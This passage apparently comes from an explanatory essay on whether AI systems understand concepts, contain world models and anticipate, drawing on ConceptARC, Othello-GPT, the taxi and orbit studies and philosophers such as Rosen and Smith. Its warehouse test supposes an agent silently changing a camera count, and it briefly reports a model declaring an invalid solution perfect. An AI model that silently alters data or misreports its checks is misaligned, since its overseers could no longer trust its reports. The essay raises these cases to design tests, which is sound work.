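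"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example that met given conditions and editing one as asked. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 27% of the time, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

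A model might misapply a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because it has several conflicting ones. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce examples and non-examples of concepts and later to judge them. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, which suggests conflicting ideas and fits the picture of a motley mix. The reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself in fewer than 2%. But when models had to answer and grade questions they had written, o3-mini did no better than average.

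All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also didn't test people on the same tasks. They only judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but some of the tasks may be harder than they look.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, can be used to compare AI models directly with people. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles involve 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour.

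With programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But the rules the models used were often not the ones the designers intended. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the colour that was most thinly spread over its area, which happened to give the right answer. In another, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

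In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell reports that when models got the grid right, they also stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The exact figures for the models are 72% to 80%. The figure for people leaves out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been wrong, the figure would drop to 74%, and the gap would almost disappear. It is therefore plausible that people state the intended rule more often than models do, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

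Using numbers to represent the colours affects the model's performance. When Beger and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?" in a related set of puzzles, GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65%. The human participants saw coloured grids, and nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers.

A system can also understand more than its score suggests. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often misread the grid. People make similar mistakes. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced the puzzles, describes many wrong answers from people who had clearly grasped the concept but made an error in applying it.

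### Newer tests

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) combined the two approaches. For each of 400 older grid puzzles, a model had to use the puzzle's rule in five ways: write it as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, create a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. These three models and two others passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

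Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. More telling, models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. But most of them ran at low reasoning effort, and nobody knows how often people would pass all five tests. The researchers had checked only that a colleague could solve each new puzzle in the usual way.

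*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve instead of ConceptARC's three. The best of the freely downloadable models tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If mistakes were spread randomly across the grids, a model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles, so the models seem to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others.

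Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations mostly group puzzles by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, and not by concepts like inside and outside. A person who had the list of 16 concepts picked the intended one for 96.75% of the puzzles, so the concepts are easy enough for a person to recognise. A model could still represent "inside" somewhere without using it to group whole puzzles. To test this, researchers could look for a feature that becomes active whenever one object contains another, then suppress it and see which puzzles the model can no longer solve.

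## Does success at a task show that a system has a model of its world?

A system can do very well at a task while representing almost nothing about its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, keeping no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

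Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that some kinds of success require a model. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, someone who sees only its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). Richens and colleagues call any good approximation of these probabilities a world model. Their standard is stricter than that of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because a record of the present state doesn't meet it.

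A goal can require the agent to reach a state now, next or eventually, or to reach several states in order. It can also offer a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 64% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but it assumes nothing else about how engineers built or trained it.

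### A robot and a sticky door

Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a hall, so its world has two states. It can push the door between them or whistle. Whistling leaves it where it is. Pushing from the kitchen always takes it into the hall, but the door sticks from the other side, so pushing from the hall takes it into the kitchen only 70% of the time. An experimenter wants to infer this probability from the robot's choices alone.

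The robot starts in the kitchen, and the experimenter gives it an either-or goal. It meets the goal if it pushes first and then gets through the door on at most k of its next ten pushes from the hall, or if it whistles first and then gets through on more than k of them. The robot can't change how often the door sticks, so it can only bet on the more likely result, and its first action shows which result it bet on.

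| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | whistle |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | whistle |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | push |

The experimenter raises k from 0 to 10 and notes where the robot switches from whistling to pushing. A perfect robot switches at 7, and 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because a door that opened 65% of the time would also produce a switch at 7. With 100 pushes instead of 10, the robot would switch at 65 for the 65% door and at 70 for the original door.

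A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8. It couldn't switch at 5, because pushing would then give it a 15% chance of success when whistling would give it 85%, and it has to do at least half as well as the best agent. The estimate therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, if P̂ is the estimate and P the true probability, the error is limited by:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

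A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each push. For the sticky door, the formula limits the error to about 0.14 if the robot is perfect at this depth. The limit is the same for a robot that is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate but can handle goals of depth 201. An agent that often fails at very long tasks may therefore have to contain as accurate a model as one that never fails at shorter ones. But the limit is loose for rare events, so the agent may have no information about a fault that jams the door once in 10,000 pushes.

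Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The procedure still worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. But these agents had learned explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment doesn't show that agents trained without a model acquire one.

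### What the theorem leaves open

However, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent needn't contain any information about how large the probabilities are if it cares only about the next step. Suppose the robot only ever has to be in the kitchen one step from now. It needs to push when it is in the hall and whistle when it is in the kitchen. It would do the same whether the door opened 70% of the time or 7%, so its choices carry no information about that probability.

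The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses the model. Suppose a lookup table like Block's listed the best action for every goal and history. The table would only retrieve actions, but the experimenter could still recover the door's 70% from it. Richens and colleagues say that they prove nothing about whether an agent plans with its model or what it knows about its environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, provided their failure rate is below one half. An odd consequence is that, in a world where every state looks the same, the best agent for the proof's goals can place its opening bet and then move at random. It may achieve its goal and have no way to notice. Cifuentes writes that the agent needs to grasp only the arithmetic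 of which bet is more likely to succeed.

The goals in these proofs test an agent's knowledge of the probabilities almost directly. An agent that bets well on how often a door will stick must be sensitive to how often it sticks. Few people would ask a household robot to get through a door at most seven times in ten, and an agent could be very useful without being good at such bets. Richens and colleagues suspect that many other sets of tasks would also be enough to reveal a model, but they haven't identified which everyday tasks would be enough.

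*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate environments, cites the theorem as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. This is right if "world model" means a set of probabilities that someone could recover. But researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent contains anything it could run as a simulation.

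### An Othello board inside a network

Researchers had found evidence of a world model inside a network a few years before the theorem. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, and a single move can change many squares and later options.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next legal move from a list of earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still read the current state of the board from its internal activity, even though the network could have relied on which moves tend to follow each other.

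The interventions are more convincing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one in which researchers changed the network's activity so that it represented an empty square as occupied. The network then predicted moves that matched the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to choose them.

The first probes had to be fairly complex because the researchers were looking for black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a much simpler probe works with these categories. The network also represents which discs a move flips, which suggests that it tracks changes to the board as well as its current layout. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*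 (2023) found that the board can be read even from a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

Other researchers think the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that each handle a particular pattern. One rule might be that a move to an empty square is legal if the next square holds an opponent's disc and the one beyond it holds the player's own. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual neurons that follow rules about the board. It also describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves.

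A network can have both a single representation of the board and a set of rules that read it. A person checking whether a move is legal might also look along each line separately. The rules would be an alternative to that representation only if they worked directly from the list of moves. In that case, changing the represented board shouldn't change the predictions so neatly.

Still, a network's model of the board may be incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained Othello networks to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the boards they produced frequently matched those on the real ones. They seem to have learned just enough of the board for the task they were originally trained on.

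Training data matter too. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues compared an Othello network trained on championship games with one trained on artificial games. When they forced unexpected moves, the championship network failed at once, while the other still produced nearly perfect games.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The 2024 study is better known for its taxi experiment. Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and a direction for each turn, then trained networks to predict the next turn. A network trained on the shortest routes between places found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

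The researchers then tested whether the networks treated the same place consistently. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. The shortest-route network scored only 0.10 on this test, where 1 is perfect. Another network, trained on random walks through the streets, scored 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from this second network's directions, the map had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist.

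The shortest-route network also did badly with detours. Without them, 99% of its routes were valid. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The wandering network did much better, with 74% of its routes still valid when the researchers replaced three-quarters of the turns.

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas re-examined the wandering network and found a very accurate map inside it, although many people had taken the strange map as proof that the network had no coherent model of Manhattan. They could read 99.6% of intersections from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. To test for the streets, they inserted the activity pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which other intersection's pattern grew most. This was the correct intersection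 for 76.6% of the streets they tested.

The network also uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the network's record of its own position to an intersection beside the destination, its next move often led straight to the destination. A separate "goal compass" represents the direction of the destination. When they removed this compass, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

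Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to errors in how the network represents its position. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns in a list of 1,600 numbers. When a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can dominate. The network may then make a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Removing the interference between patterns cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

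This also changes what the consistency test shows. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and found that the network represented the shared position correctly in every pair. But 94 pairs still failed the test, because the network stopped tracking its position correctly during the continuation. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues had compared the strange map with a map drawn from correct routes with random errors, and the second map looked much better. A network that loses track of its position doesn't make random errors, which may be why the comparison was misleading.

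The network trained on wandering routes has the accurate map, and it also handled detours best. The network trained on shortest routes gave excellent directions until something unexpected happened, and its map may well be much poorer.

### Ellipses and forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also acts on many other things. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

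Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planetary positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these formulas contained only the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced the correct law every time.

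*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the problem was how the network received positions. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly, so it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

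Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. What the network learned then depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe could read the force better than the shape.

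The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that represented forces, so someone looking for Newton's law would have chosen the wrong network by picking the better predictor. The difference could matter if a collision knocked a planet off course. A network that computed forces could continue from two new positions, while one that fitted ellipses would be fitting a single curve to parts of two different orbits. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to cope better with unfamiliar cases, but their experiments don't test this. They also chose to give the force-based network two positions because Newton's law requires only two, so their prior knowledge of the law helped the network.

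### How the theorem and the failures fit together

According to the theorem, a system needs a model to succeed at a wide range of goals. The shortest-route taxi network succeeded only at a narrow range. Handling detours would have widened that range, but the network failed at them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the network to contain an accurate map.

The wandering network had a good model and still failed, so failing at a task doesn't show that a system lacks a model. Leela's network similarly found winning moves but played others. Richens and colleagues allow that an agent with an accurate model might plan badly. Their procedure could then miss the model, whereas a probe might find it.

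The theorem doesn't cover the orbit network, because the network has no goals and takes no actions. Even an agent that met all the theorem's conditions wouldn't need Newton's law, because the theorem guarantees only the probabilities of what happens next. Richens and colleagues add that these probabilities often don't settle which of two things causes the other when both change together. An agent could predict perfectly when a boiler's pressure will be low and its radiators cold without representing which depends on which. For Grimm, understanding the heating consists of seeing that dependence.

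### Newer and larger systems

The taxi, orbit and Othello networks are specialized and much smaller than current language models, which are trained on text that covers maps, physics and board games. Early general-purpose models were still poor at navigating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests of routes, shortcuts and detours in which models up to GPT-4 made up paths that didn't exist and repeatedly looped back to places they had already visited.

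In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), models had to draw a route on a map made of text symbols. GPT-5 succeeded every time at all three difficulty levels, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did well at the easiest level but never succeeded at the other two. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) made the task harder by showing only part of the surroundings at a time. GPT-5 again reached the goal every time, and only models trained to reason before answering navigated well.

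The first test gives little evidence of an internal map, because the prompt contained the whole map. The second is better evidence that GPT-5 can keep track of a place as it moves through it, though it could do some of this tracking in its written reasoning. Richens and colleagues' procedure would suit such systems well, because it requires only observing their choices. An experimenter could let an agent explore an invented building with unreliable doors, then give it either-or goals involving the doors.

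Another approach is to ask a language model to write its world model down as a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) did this with five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For games with known rules, 134 of 135 programs passed the validity checks, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. The most common error was adding structure that the game didn't have. Extra structure needn't lead to wrong predictions, so these figures don't show how many of the programs would mislead a planner. In open-ended situations, 10 of the 11 programs by Claude Opus 5 included chance events, compared with 1 of the 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

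## Must a system be alive, conscious or have something at stake to anticipate?

GPT-5 can keep track of its position in surroundings that it sees only piece by piece, but a critic like Nadin would still say that it reacts and doesn't anticipate. Better tracking wouldn't change his mind, because his objection is that machines aren't alive. Other critics think that machines lack goals of their own, a commitment to the truth, or an experience of time. Experiments could contradict some of these views, while the truth of others depends on what "anticipate" means.

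### Plants, cats and boilers

In western New York, native plants begin to go dormant in August, weeks before the first frost. Tropical flowers in the same gardens keep blooming until the frost kills them. Judith Rosen gives this example in her preface to *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012; first published in 1985), a book by her father, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He argues that organisms contain predictive models of themselves and their surroundings and act now on what these models predict. In the native plants, shortening days set off preparations for winter. The tropical flowers come from places without such winters, so nothing in them connects short days with frost.

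Rosen defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment (or both) and changes its state now in line with the model's predictions about a later time. Nadin, in *Predictive and Anticipatory Computing*, uses a similar idea to separate living things from computers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The current state of an anticipatory system depends on possible future states as well as past ones.
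2. The current state of a deterministic computer depends only on its past states.
3. Living things aren't deterministic machines, and they prepare for changes before the causes arrive.
4. Therefore living things anticipate, and computers don't.

Nadin illustrates this with a falling stone and a falling cat of equal weight. Gravity acts on both, but the stone falls passively, while the cat turns in the air to prepare for landing.

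However, "depends on a possible future state" can mean two things. If it means that the future itself acts on the present, the cat doesn't anticipate either, because the landing can't affect the cat before it happens. If it means that something in the present represents the future, a computer can qualify. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, discusses an equation that makes the second meaning explicit:

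S(t + 1) = F(S(t), S*(t + 1))

S(t) is the system's current state, S*(t + 1) is its estimate of its next state, and F is the rule that combines them. The estimate already exists at time t, so it can have effects then. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, an introduction to the theory, also stresses that such systems don't violate causality.

Suppose a heating controller has to warm a house from 16 to 20 degrees by seven in the morning. It uses a model of the house and its own boiler to calculate that the rooms will warm by 2 degrees an hour on a mild night and by 1.5 on a cold one, so it starts the boiler at 5:00 if the forecast is mild and at 4:20 if it is cold. The controller meets Rosen's definition because it has a predictive model of itself and its surroundings and acts now on a prediction about seven o'clock.

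Rosen thought that organisms can't be reduced to machines, but his definition doesn't include that claim. He also wrote that he was interested in model-based behaviour regardless of how the model arose or whether it was any good. It would be odd to count a plant's inherited response to short days as a predictive model but not the controller's calculation. Chrisley requires the equation to describe what really causes the system to change, so a stone doesn't become an anticipatory system just because someone describes it as one. The controller also meets this requirement, since a different forecast would change when it starts the boiler.

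Nadin also argues that a computer would have to be in two states at once to anticipate. But a chess program can store the position it predicts after four moves while the real board stays as it is, so it can represent a future state without being in it. Nadin also describes an Apple patent for a phone that uses its vibration motor to turn in mid-air so that it won't land on its screen, and he calls this engineering inspired by anticipation in living things. If the phone turns because of a prediction about how it will land, it is hard to see what a falling cat does that the phone doesn't, apart from being alive.

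Nadin's *Machine intelligence* (2018) gives another reason to think that people aren't computers. People stop when they have finished a task or see that they can't do it, whereas a computer may run forever, and no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. But someone who gives up after an hour hasn't worked out whether the procedure they were following would eventually have finished, and a programmer can give a computer the same one-hour limit.

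### Four conditions for anticipation

Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, defend the contrast between organisms and AI with a more detailed reading of Rosen. They set four conditions for an anticipatory system:

- It contains a model of something else, and the model influences the rest of the system.
- The model's present state represents a future state of that thing, so the model has to run faster than the world.
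- The system uses these predictions to interact with the thing.
- The model helps to preserve some property of the system, for example by keeping an organism from falling apart.

A delivery robot could apparently meet all four. Before each trip, it might simulate the route, work out whether its battery will last, and recharge if it won't.

Soto-Astorga and Letelier classify language models and deep reinforcement learning as reactive. They argue that these systems compute each state from earlier ones, and that they contain summaries of their training data rather than models that simulate events before they happen. MuZero is a counterexample, because it learned by deep reinforcement learning and can simulate 800 lines of play before it makes one move.

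They also argue that the physical processes of an anticipatory model must correspond to those of its surroundings. No computation can meet this requirement, they say, because the same program can run on different hardware. This would exclude every computer, whatever program it ran and however well it prepared for the future. Still, researchers do use computational models to explain anticipation in animals. In *Anticipations control behavior*, Butz and Hoffmann (2002) found that model-free learning couldn't reproduce rats' behavior in some simple experiments, and they proposed a learned predictive model instead.

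### A fielder and two lasers

One can also keep the contrast by saying that machines anticipate only weakly. Daniel Dubois of the University of Liège called anticipation weak if a system relies on a model to predict the future, and strong if the anticipation arises from the system itself. Strong anticipation can be the simpler of the two, despite its name.

*On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) explains the difference between weak and strong anticipation with a baseball player catching a high ball. He could in theory use the laws of mechanics to calculate where it will land, which would be weak anticipation. It is easier to watch the ball as if it were moving up a vertical screen in front of him, and run so that its image keeps rising at a constant speed.

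This works because of how the ball flies. Suppose it stays in the air for T seconds and covers v metres of ground per second. If we ignore air resistance, its height after t seconds is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It still has to travel v(T − t) metres over the ground. For a player standing where the ball will land, the height of the image is proportional to the first quantity divided by the second:

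½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

This grows at a constant rate. The ball will land behind him if its image speeds up and in front of him if its image slows down. He can reach the right spot without working out where it is.

By the standards of computer science, a player who only follows this rule is reactive, because he doesn't evaluate predicted consequences when he chooses how to run. Stepp and Turvey themselves ask whether much apparent anticipation might be reactive behaviour that arises from how an organism is connected to its surroundings. Riegler (2001), in *The role of anticipation in cognition*, favours strong anticipation partly because it can explain the behaviour of animals we wouldn't credit with internal models of themselves.

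Strong anticipation doesn't require life either. Stepp and Turvey describe an experiment with two connected lasers. Light from the first laser travels round a loop and affects that laser again after a delay, τ. The second laser receives light from the first with almost no delay. If x and y describe the states of the two lasers, and x′ and y′ are their rates of change, then:

x′(t) = −a x(t) − b sin x(t − τ)

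y′(t) = −a y(t) − b sin x(t)

Here a and b are constants. Moving the first equation forward by τ gives x′(t + τ) = −a x(t + τ) − b sin x(t), which has the same form as the second. Any initial difference between y(t) and x(t + τ) shrinks towards zero, so the second laser comes to do now what the first will do τ later, even when the first fluctuates chaotically.

The heating controller therefore anticipates weakly and the lasers anticipate strongly, although none of them is alive. If anticipating means acting now because of an expected state, the lasers don't anticipate, because they have no expectations. The controller does have an expectation, which is its prediction about seven o'clock.

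### Whose goals?

The controller gains nothing from a warm house, however accurate its predictions are. The biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks this matters. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), he argues that artificial "agents" aren't proper agents and won't become so. He and several colleagues have since developed a related argument about relevance. Put together, the reasoning is roughly this:

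1. A living thing constantly makes and repairs itself, and dies if it fails.
2. Only a system that maintains itself in this way has goals of its own. A program's goals come from the people who build or use it.
3. What is relevant in a situation depends on one's goals.
4. Therefore a program can't pick out what is relevant for itself, and somebody has to define its problem first.

Jaeger contrasts small worlds, in which all problems are well defined, with large worlds, in which most aren't. Chess is a small world because the rules define the legal moves and what counts as winning. A shopkeeper lives in a large world because her sales might depend on the weather, a new bus route or a rumour about her fish, and nobody gives her a list of what to consider. If Jaeger is right, an AI system could calculate the consequences of her options only after a person had decided which facts mattered.

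Soto-Astorga and Letelier add that machines without a norm of their own can't make mistakes. An organism makes a mistake when its action fails to preserve its organisation, but they think nothing comparable exists in a reactive system.

Selection-based accounts of function offer another source of norms. According to philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived and spread by doing so. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they didn't spread because of it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so it is failing at its function. Training can play a similar role to evolution, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of features. Training strengthened the robot's tendency to open the left door because the door led to food, so when the robot walks towards spoiled food, its behaviour fails to do what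 training selected it for.

This gives the robot's behaviour a function, but a heart has a function too, and nobody thinks it has goals. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning does more than give a system functions. In supervised learning, a system learns to give the right output for each input, as when a program learns to label photographs of cats. In reinforcement learning, an output can become more likely because of what it leads to later. The trained system can then exploit its own effects on what it encounters next. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning. By this standard, even the model-free robot is an agent.

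But we can't always tell what a system is pursuing from what training selected for. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that an agent trained with a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. If the food was always on the left during training, the robot might have learned to seek food or just to go left, and both would have earned the same reward. An experimenter could find out which by moving the food.

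Jaeger could reply that somebody else chose the reward, but that doesn't obviously make the goal any less the robot's own. Evolution gave people hunger, and parents teach their children to value honesty, yet people regard both as their own.

The anticipated outcome needn't affect one's own survival either. A woman who knows she is dying may plan for her grandchildren's education. Her plan can't keep her alive, but it is clearly foresight. Jaeger could say that the woman can have goals only because she is an organism. Goals may have first arisen in organisms, but it doesn't follow that they can't arise in any other way.

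The claim about relevance is easier to test. Researchers could give an agent a vague job, such as getting the village hall ready for Saturday, along with thousands of emails and bookings. One email would show that Saturday's event is a funeral, which affects the music, seating and decorations, but nobody would tell the agent to look for it. If Jaeger is right, agents should do badly on such jobs unless a person first narrows down the task.

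Some evidence supports him. Ward notes that language models sometimes change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt. Claude's rewriting of Bun is weak evidence against him, because the old program defined most of the problem.

If agents did well on many unfamiliar jobs of this kind, Jaeger could still say that they had borrowed their sense of what matters from the people who wrote their training text. That might be true, but the agents would be picking out what was relevant in situations nobody had prepared for them. The remaining disagreement would be about whether this ability was their own.

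### Coffee that jumps

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith is also interested in what AI systems care about, but he starts from truth, not survival. In *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Scientific American, he distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the manipulation of representations that a system receives as input. Judgment is the experienced, open-minded thinking that we have in mind when we say that someone "has good judgment". His argument can be set out like this:

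1. AI systems only manipulate representations.
2. To understand what its representations are about, a system has to hold them accountable to the world. It has to distinguish appearance from reality and defer to reality.
3. This requires commitment. The system must care about the truth and be vulnerable to real threats.
4. AI systems have no such commitment, so they don't understand what they are talking about.

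Smith imagines that the cup of coffee in front of him seems to leap two inches into the air. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had knocked the desk, that something he drank was affecting him, or that there was an earthquake. He would treat the impossible event as a sign that he had misunderstood something and try to find out what.

In this example, Smith describes his perceptual system as delivering a hypothesis to his cortex. So his brain also works on representations, and it can compare them with the world only by getting more of them. His commitment to the world must therefore show in what he does when those representations conflict, which suggests testing an AI system in the same way.

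Suppose an agent manages a warehouse, and a camera reports 40 boxes on a shelf that holds 30. The agent could record 40, or change the figure to 30 without saying so. If it defers to the world, it should try to find out what happened, perhaps by counting again with another camera or asking the staff. A test of this should make checking use up something the agent needs, such as time for its other work, and give the agent no reason to think that anyone will notice if it doesn't check.

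In half the trials, the camera's report should be accurate because someone has extended the shelf. Otherwise an agent could pass by distrusting every surprising report. Experimenters should also invent new kinds of impossibility, since a language model may have been trained on many stories about faulty cameras.

Smith thinks judgment also includes questioning one's own categories. To test this, the experimenters could add boxes that are neither "in stock" nor "sold" because the warehouse has lent them to a museum. An agent that forces them into one of the two categories will make mistakes when the museum returns them. A better agent would notice that its categories don't fit and propose a new one.

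Earlier models often handled conflicts of this kind badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked an illegal river crossing and declared it perfect, and the agents that Qian and colleagues studied often used an exact simulation only to confirm a guess they already favoured. People make similar mistakes, such as following navigation software down a visibly closed road. The important questions are how often a system looks for the source of a conflict and whether it still does so when looking takes a lot of work.

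Caring about the truth doesn't always depend on being under threat. A retired mathematician may spend a week looking for an error in an old proof, although nothing bad will happen to her if she misses it. An agent that reliably gave up time and resources to correct its picture of the world still wouldn't satisfy Smith if nothing in the world could threaten it. Smith would need to explain what further understanding the agent would gain by being vulnerable.

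### Seeing oneself in the future

The psychologist Endel Tulving thought that remembering one's past and imagining one's future both depend on an awareness of oneself as existing through time, which he called autonoetic consciousness. After a motorcycle accident, a Canadian man known as K.C. could no longer remember any event from his own life, though he still knew many facts and could play chess. When Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he didn't know and described his mind as blank.

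Tulving was writing about people and other animals, but his view suggests an argument about AI:

1. To foresee something is to project oneself into the future and experience it in advance.
2. This requires a conscious awareness of oneself in time.
3. We have no good reason to think that AI systems have such awareness.
4. Therefore we have no good reason to think that AI systems foresee anything, however well they predict.

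Later studies of patients like K.C. make it doubtful that all foresight involves this kind of experience. In 2012 Donna Kwan and colleagues asked K.C. to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. He weighed the delay much as healthy people do, although he couldn't imagine receiving the money. In 2002 Stanley Klein and colleagues described another patient, D.B., who couldn't imagine his own future but could discuss problems the world might face.

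A town council that considers several flood scenarios needs the kind of ability that D.B. kept, because nobody on the council has to imagine standing in the water. However, the two men's cases don't show that foresight is possible without any consciousness, because both were conscious and had acquired much of their knowledge before their injuries.

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues more generally that thinking doesn't depend on experience. He uses Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone, for example how pain feels. Access consciousness means information is available to many parts of a mind at once, so a person can talk about it, reason with it and act on it. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he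 thinks they depend on forms of access that current AI models can reproduce. He doesn't claim that AI has experiences.

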